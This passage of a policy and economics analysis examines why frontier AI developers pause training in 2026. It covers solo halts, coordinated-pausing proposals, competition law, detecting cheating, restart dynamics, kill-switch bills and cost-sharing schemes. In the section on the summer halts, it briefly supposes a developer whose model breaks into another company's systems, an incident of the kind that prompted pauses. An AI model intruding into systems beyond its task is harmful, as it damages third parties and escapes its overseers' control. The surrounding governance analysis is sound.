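| OpenAI, 2025 framework | at critical capability, until it has specified safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must stay above the rival's |
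| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | no firm duty, though a hold may be part of its response | whether it follows the framework at all |

All three companies made exceptions for rivals, as the two-developer table would predict. The exceptions differ mainly in the burden of proof. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is behaving badly before it relaxes its rules, while Anthropic now has to find evidence about its rivals before its duty to delay begins. If the evidence is unclear, OpenAI is still bound by its duty but Anthropic is not. OpenAI's duty is the firmest of the three, but it may not last, because the company began to rewrite its framework in August 2026.

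### The summer of 2026 as a test

Halting alone can make sense for a developer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training for weeks without an agreement, and neither could rely on the other to stop too.

The halting inequality can explain this even if neither company was especially generous, because the halts were cheap. OpenAI's two-week pause probably cost between $19 million and $96 million in lost computing if it found equally good work for most of the chips. For a developer that expected another serious incident to cost it $1 billion, such a pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of one by 2 to 10 percentage points, which seems achievable after a real incident.

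The companies also bore an unusually large share of this kind of harm. A developer whose model breaks into another company's systems faces legal claims and angry customers. It may also lose staff, and the government may restrict its products, as it had done to Anthropic in June. A catastrophe that harmed millions would be far worse, but the developer would bear a much smaller fraction of the harm. The inequality therefore predicts that developers will halt for moderate harms they have already seen but hesitate over enormous ones that haven't happened yet.

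The written promises explain less about the pauses. Anthropic paused five months after dropping its general duty to do so. OpenAI still had such a duty, but seems to have paused before it applied. Axios reported on 30 July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause model training. That was about a week before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The promise may have affected OpenAI's later decisions, such as the hold on its largest planned run.

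Anthropic's pre-training delay in November is harder to justify financially, because the company said no incident had prompted it. By the earlier estimates, the delay could cost roughly $1 billion in computing and lost sales. Even if it were certain to prevent a $1 billion loss, the savings would barely cover that cost. Either Anthropic was counting harm to other people, or it expected the delay to cost less.

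There is some evidence that Anthropic could expect to lose less from a halt. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had been spreading that weekend, so investors may not have been responding to the delay. Amodei also argues that responsible choices help Anthropic to recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, so that those companies will copy those practices. If a halt attracts good researchers, that would offset part of its cost.

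Public pressure may also have mattered. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, according to Nolan. Criticism like this makes it harder to continue training, even for a developer that has not promised to pause. But criticism is less predictable than a promise, and a company may decide to wait until it passes.

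The benefit of the delay is also uncertain. Lifland estimates that postponing one pre-training run by six weeks, while research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He expects Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company maintains the wait throughout the period of fastest progress. The six-week delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, which were its stated reasons.

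Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. A leader can halt more easily than a company that is catching up, so its example may be weak evidence of what the others would do. None of the 2026 halts lasted long enough for a rival to take a lasting lead, which is the situation Anthropic's February argument was about. No developer has yet had to choose between keeping its lead and halting with no end date.

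## Proposals for pausing together

A developer that halts alone may lose customers and its lead, but it keeps most of both if its main rivals stop too. In the two-developer example, a six-week halt cost a company $1.9 billion if it stopped alone and $0.4 billion if its rival also stopped. Researchers use the term "coordinated pausing" for several developers halting together under agreed conditions.

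A joint halt still leaves chips idle, and they may be harder to reuse than in a solo halt. A developer that stops alone can use its spare chips to serve more customers or rent them to a rival. If four developers stop at once, the most likely renters have spare chips of their own, and all four try to sell more of the same service. Prices would probably fall, which would help customers but reduce income from the freed chips. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips costs $252 million over six weeks. If its owner can replace only 50% of the lost value instead of 80%, the loss rises from $50 million to $126 million, still much less than the $1.5 billion in lost customers that a joint halt avoids.

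### How coordinated pausing would work

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed scheme in their 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises it in five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
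3. Other developers receive notice of the failure. They stop developing and deploying similar models too, and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and developers put adequate safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

A failed test triggers the pause, so it can begin before anyone is harmed, whereas OpenAI's halts in 2026 followed incidents. The scheme also covers deployment, which OpenAI and Anthropic continued during their training halts. Withdrawing a deployed model could cost more than leaving the whole hypothetical cluster idle. If a developer earns $100 million a day and a model similar to the failed one brings in 11% of that, withdrawing it for six weeks costs $462 million.

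How a joint pause affects competition depends on which models count as similar. Suppose company A is four months ahead of company B, and A's newest model fails a test. If B has nothing similar yet, it can keep training for up to four months before it builds a model that would fail too. A two-month pause would then halve A's lead. To protect the leader, the scheme would have to cover its rivals' unfinished models. A company that is behind can also fail a test through carelessness and force a leader whose own model passed to stop.

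The rule for resuming also affects how developers behave during the pause. If each developer can restart as soon as its own models are safe, the first to find a fix has a reason to keep it secret. If all must wait for the slowest, they have a reason to share the fix, but one slow developer can delay the rest.

Each joint halt would cost a developer less than a solo one, but halts would be more frequent because a developer would also stop when another developer's model failed a test. Suppose four developers each expect to fail a test once every five years. Halting alone at $1.9 billion a time costs each of them an average of $380 million a year. Under the joint scheme, each halts four times as often at $0.4 billion a time, which averages $320 million a year. With a fifth developer, the joint figure rises to $400 million and halting alone is cheaper. This comparison probably understates the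 case for joint halts. Rival models tend to reach the same capabilities within months of each other, so one joint halt might deal with a danger that would otherwise have stopped each company in turn.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Felstead assesses the risk that each would break American competition law:

| Version | Why developers pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | public pressure | little |
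| Pausing agreement | a contract with each other | considerable |
| Mutual auditor | separate contracts with the same auditor | easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Pausing requirements | a law or regulation | none |

Under a pausing agreement, the developers hire a third party to run the tests and promise to tell each other about failures. With a mutual auditor, each developer promises the auditor that it will pause if any participating developer's model fails.

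Voluntary pausing is the weakest proposal because a developer can't know whether its rivals will follow. In the two-developer example, if a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will also pause, its expected cost is $1.15 billion, still almost three times what it would be if both were certain to pause.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement addressed to the US government. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They don't ask anyone to pause now, but they ask the government to support an international effort to develop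 the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. A later version of the site gives 1,171, and Willison records 1,324. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

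The letter asks the government to act and commits no developer to anything, so endorsing it required little of the companies. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, even before the government gets involved.

A month later, Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, where the company puts safety before speed in its own decisions, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination between government and industry. It wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for field-wide pacing as soon as possible. In an earlier essay, the company said a credible pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They would also have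 to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

On 3 September, the legislators behind frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all the leading developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with outside parties to verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

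Amodei published his plan on 12 September. It has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

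By early December, these companies had announced no joint halt, and Anthropic had decided on its own to delay pre-training in November. The companies may not intend a joint halt, since Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training" but taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. Such a rule would mostly delay new models and leave few chips idle, because developers could keep experimenting and testing while they waited.

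### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reasons for them, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could easily count as an agreement to limit output. The terms that make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the companies had agreed to it.

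Even if a court considered the reasons, it might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once argued that it had to ban competitive bidding because competition on price would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, within a week after Amodei's essay, claiming that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to companies slowing down individually, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Almost all of their evidence is public statements, including the July letter.

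Amodei wrote that some talks between companies would need a narrow government waiver, and Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs use Amodei's remark to show that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's to show intent. A company that asks in public whether a pause is legal may therefore create evidence against itself.

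Plaintiffs who win such a case can collect three times their losses. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month, and a court decides that a six-week pause made the service 5% less valuable to them. They lost $69 million, so the companies owe $207 million. That is close to what the hypothetical cluster costs in six idle weeks, although several companies would split the damages. The US Justice Department can also bring criminal cases, which executives may fear more than damages.

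Companies can lawfully halt at the same time if they decide separately. A law requiring the pause would also remove the antitrust objection, since obeying it isn't a conspiracy. Felstead thinks there is a reasonable argument for applying the more lenient standard to an intermediate option, a mutual auditor with objective tests. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), he argues that policymakers already have the tools to protect safety work. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, have since opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors that could lead to clearer guidance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

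The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection.

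The suspicion is reasonable. Research computing cost Anthropic up to $78 million a day in the third quarter. If all the leading companies agreed to train less, they could eventually order fewer chips without falling behind each other, and customers would get worse models for the same price. A general permission to agree on the pace of development would invite this abuse. A narrow exemption would reduce that risk if it covered only pauses that follow a failed test and end when developers meet a published standard.

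### Cheating that nobody detects

In the two-developer example, each side gains $0.7 billion if it secretly keeps training while the other stops. To deter a company that cares only about money, an agreement needs:

> chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $1.4 billion. With a 90% chance, about $780 million is enough.

Large pre-training runs are relatively easy to detect because they occupy tens of thousands of chips at once and many employees know about them. RL is probably easier to hide, because a model generating attempts at tasks looks a lot like a model serving customers. This is a problem for verifying a pause, since RL is what OpenAI stopped in both of its halts.

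Amodei's main answer is the embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic has committed to this whatever its rivals do. The evaluators could check a company's records of running jobs, but might not know about a cluster the company left out of them. Cloud suppliers' bills could help them find one at OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, because the suppliers know how many chips each company has. Google owns its chips, so evaluators would need another way to count them.

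Employees are another safeguard against a company secretly breaking a pause. More than a thousand people at these companies have signed a letter in favour of pacing, and the company would have to hide the breach from them.

The agreement may also work even when some cheating goes undetected, if halts are short. A company that cheats during a two-week halt gains only two weeks of training, which may not be worth the risk of a scandal. During a year-long halt it could build a much better model, so the agreement would need far stronger checks.

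### Developers outside the scheme

A joint halt by four American companies would still give every other developer time to catch up. American officials worry most about Chinese developers. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists global competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown. The White House doesn't want the US to lose its edge over China. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) also says competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

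A short halt uses up only a little of the lead. Suppose the members of the scheme are nine months ahead of the best outsider and halt for a total of four weeks a year. If the outsider progresses as fast as the members do when working, it catches up in a little under ten years. If the members instead halt indefinitely, it catches up in nine months. The objection is therefore strong against a long pause and fairly weak against a few short ones.

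Outsiders may also slow down when the leaders do, because some of them learn from the leaders' published research or train their models on the output of better ones. Amodei wants the government to crack down on the latter practice. During the kind of pause Alaga and Schuett propose, developers would publish no related research and deploy no similar models, so outsiders would have less to copy. But Chinese companies do plenty of original research, and a long pause would give them a reason to do more.

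The members could agree to resume if an outsider came within, say, three months of them. This would protect them and might persuade more companies to join, but the pause could then end just when several developers were close to building something dangerous. The members would also need good information about foreign laboratories. Including those laboratories would be better, which is why Anthropic wants any pause to cover several countries. Amodei puts coordination with authoritarian governments last in his plan and expects compliance to be hard to verify.

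If companies voluntarily agreed to pause together, a new American company could refuse to join and take their customers. A law that applies to every company above a certain size could prevent this.

### A rush when the halt ends

Data centres continue to open during a halt, so developers restart with more chips than they had when they stopped. They can use these to catch up:

> time regained = length of the run × (1 − chips before the halt ÷ chips after it)

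Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's fleet grew nearly fourfold in 2024. If a developer's fleet grows at that rate, and it puts the whole fleet into a run that would have taken 90 days before the halt, the results are:

| Length of halt | Time regained | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 days | 10 days |
| 42 days | 13 days | 29 days |
| 180 days | 43 days | 137 days |
| 365 days | 66 days | 299 days |

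The developer can regain at most the 90 days that the run would have taken. These figures probably overstate how much time extra chips save, since doubling the chips doesn't quite double the speed and a fleet as big as those of 2026 is harder to quadruple. Extra chips therefore shorten the delay from a halt but don't eliminate it. A shorter delay harms the developer less and gives everyone else less time to prepare.

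The bigger danger is that developers use the new chips to train larger models instead of finishing sooner. The first models after a long halt could then be a much bigger step up than usual, and their weaknesses would be harder to predict from earlier models. If everyone restarts on the same day, each company has a reason to cut testing so it can finish first.

A staged restart would help. It could limit the first runs to the size of the largest run before the halt and then raise the limit each month. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in August, when it approved its jobs one at a time. The limit would leave some of the new chips without training work, so the cost of idle capacity would continue after the halt. A slower, steady pace, as Amodei proposes, would avoid the problem of a single restart date altogether.

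### Orders to stop

A legal order that covers every developer in a country removes most of the competitive disadvantage of stopping there, because none of them can gain by continuing. An order to one company leaves its rivals free to compete, as when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June 2026 and OpenAI could keep selling its own.

A general order also spreads the remaining costs differently. The company with the dangerous model usually pays for the delay in a voluntary halt, but an order to all developers makes careful companies pay for another company's failure. A pause of the same length also costs some companies far more than others. Google can move its chips to other products and cloud customers, while a young company that only trains models has no other use for them. Suppliers could also bear part of the cost if the order stopped them from providing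 computing power.

American law doesn't yet give the government a specific power to stop dangerous training runs. The best-known proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures for a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

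Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill's orders would apply when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, and that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a powerful model. A training run would probably fall outside the bill unless the same model was already deployed.

A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. By the earlier estimate, Claude Fable 5 would have earned Anthropic about $17 million a day during its withdrawal, slightly less than the maximum fine. A more popular model could earn more than that, so the fine alone might not deter its developer, though few companies would openly defy the government for the difference.

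The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, is broader in one respect, because it provides for federal oversight of the development of frontier AI as well as its deployment. That makes it a more natural place for rules about training.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It sets no point at which they must automatically stop training. The European Commission can demand safeguards, restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, and since August 2026 it can also impose fines. But the Act largely exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, so its power over an unfinished training run is debatable.

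The EU's code of practice comes closer to a duty to halt. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its serious risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding. Each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the commitment resembles a company safety policy more than a government order, but a regulator can ask whether the developer followed it.

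The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that earns $100 million a day would pay at most $1.1 billion. That is less than the $1.9 billion cost of halting alone for six weeks, but well above the $0.4 billion cost of halting with its rivals. The fine is therefore a stronger incentive to halt if the Commission applies the rules to every developer at once.

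### Sharing the cost

Developers could lower the cost of idle capacity by agreeing on evaluation breaks long in advance. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its research is a small version of this, although it's one company's decision and leaves the chips running. If developers knew the dates of a common break, they could schedule maintenance and small experiments then, so fewer chips would stand idle than in a sudden stop. But they would also have a reason to rush to finish runs before the break, and to delay reporting a danger until the break, when stopping would cost them nothing extra.

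Halting every developer for the same length of time mainly protects each one's lead over its rivals. The Future of Life Institute proposed a six-month halt of this kind in 2023. A fixed length is easy to understand and lets companies plan the restart. But a company that has just released a model loses much less during the halt than one that is about to, so each would try to have the halt start right after its own release. The end date also doesn't depend on whether safety problems have been fixed. A developer that hasn't fixed its own by then has a strong reason to restart anyway, because its rivals will.

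Felstead's 2025 paper lists several forms of cooperation that could make the repair cheaper, including sharing computing power for safety work and testing each other's models. Four companies that would each spend $20 million to find the same fix could instead work together and spend $5 million each. A joint halt would also free up chips for this work. But each company would prefer that the others do the work, and may withhold its best methods because they also improve its products. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. For a training halt, they would have to let each other test unfinished ones.

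OpenAI's charter makes a more radical proposal. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual task) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. The leader could then pause with less risk of being overtaken, since it would have one fewer rival. But every company has a reason to claim that it is the safety-conscious project that is close, and Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define "safety-conscious" or "close". The arrangement could also break competition law once OpenAI agreed on the details with a competitor.

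A common fund could work like insurance. Each developer would pay in every year, and the fund would cover the cost of idle capacity for any member that had to halt. Suppose four members each have a 20% chance a year of a two-week halt that costs $84 million. Each would contribute its expected cost of $16.8 million a year, for a total of $67.2 million. A single halt in the first year would cost more than that, so the fund would need reserves. Like an ordinary insurer, it would need far larger reserves if the halts were joint, because all four members would claim at the same time.

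Insurance would also make developers less careful, because a fault that leads to a halt would cost them less. The fund could reduce this problem by paying only part of the loss or by charging members with a poor record more. It would probably have to exclude the loss of customers and of a competitive lead, which are often the largest losses, because nobody can measure them well enough to settle a claim. Without legal protection, the fund could also look like a cartel in court, since cartels have often paid their members to produce less.

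Governments could compensate developers for halts that they order. Taxpayers would then bear the cost of idle chips, which could be large. At OpenAI's 2026 spending rate, two weeks of its research computing alone costs up to $960 million. A developer that expects compensation has a reason to wait for an order instead of halting on its own, and a government that has to pay may hesitate to order a halt. Paying only developers that report a problem early would give them a reason to look for dangers and disclose them, but it would also give a company whose training run is going badly a reason to find a danger to report, so that it gets paid to stop.
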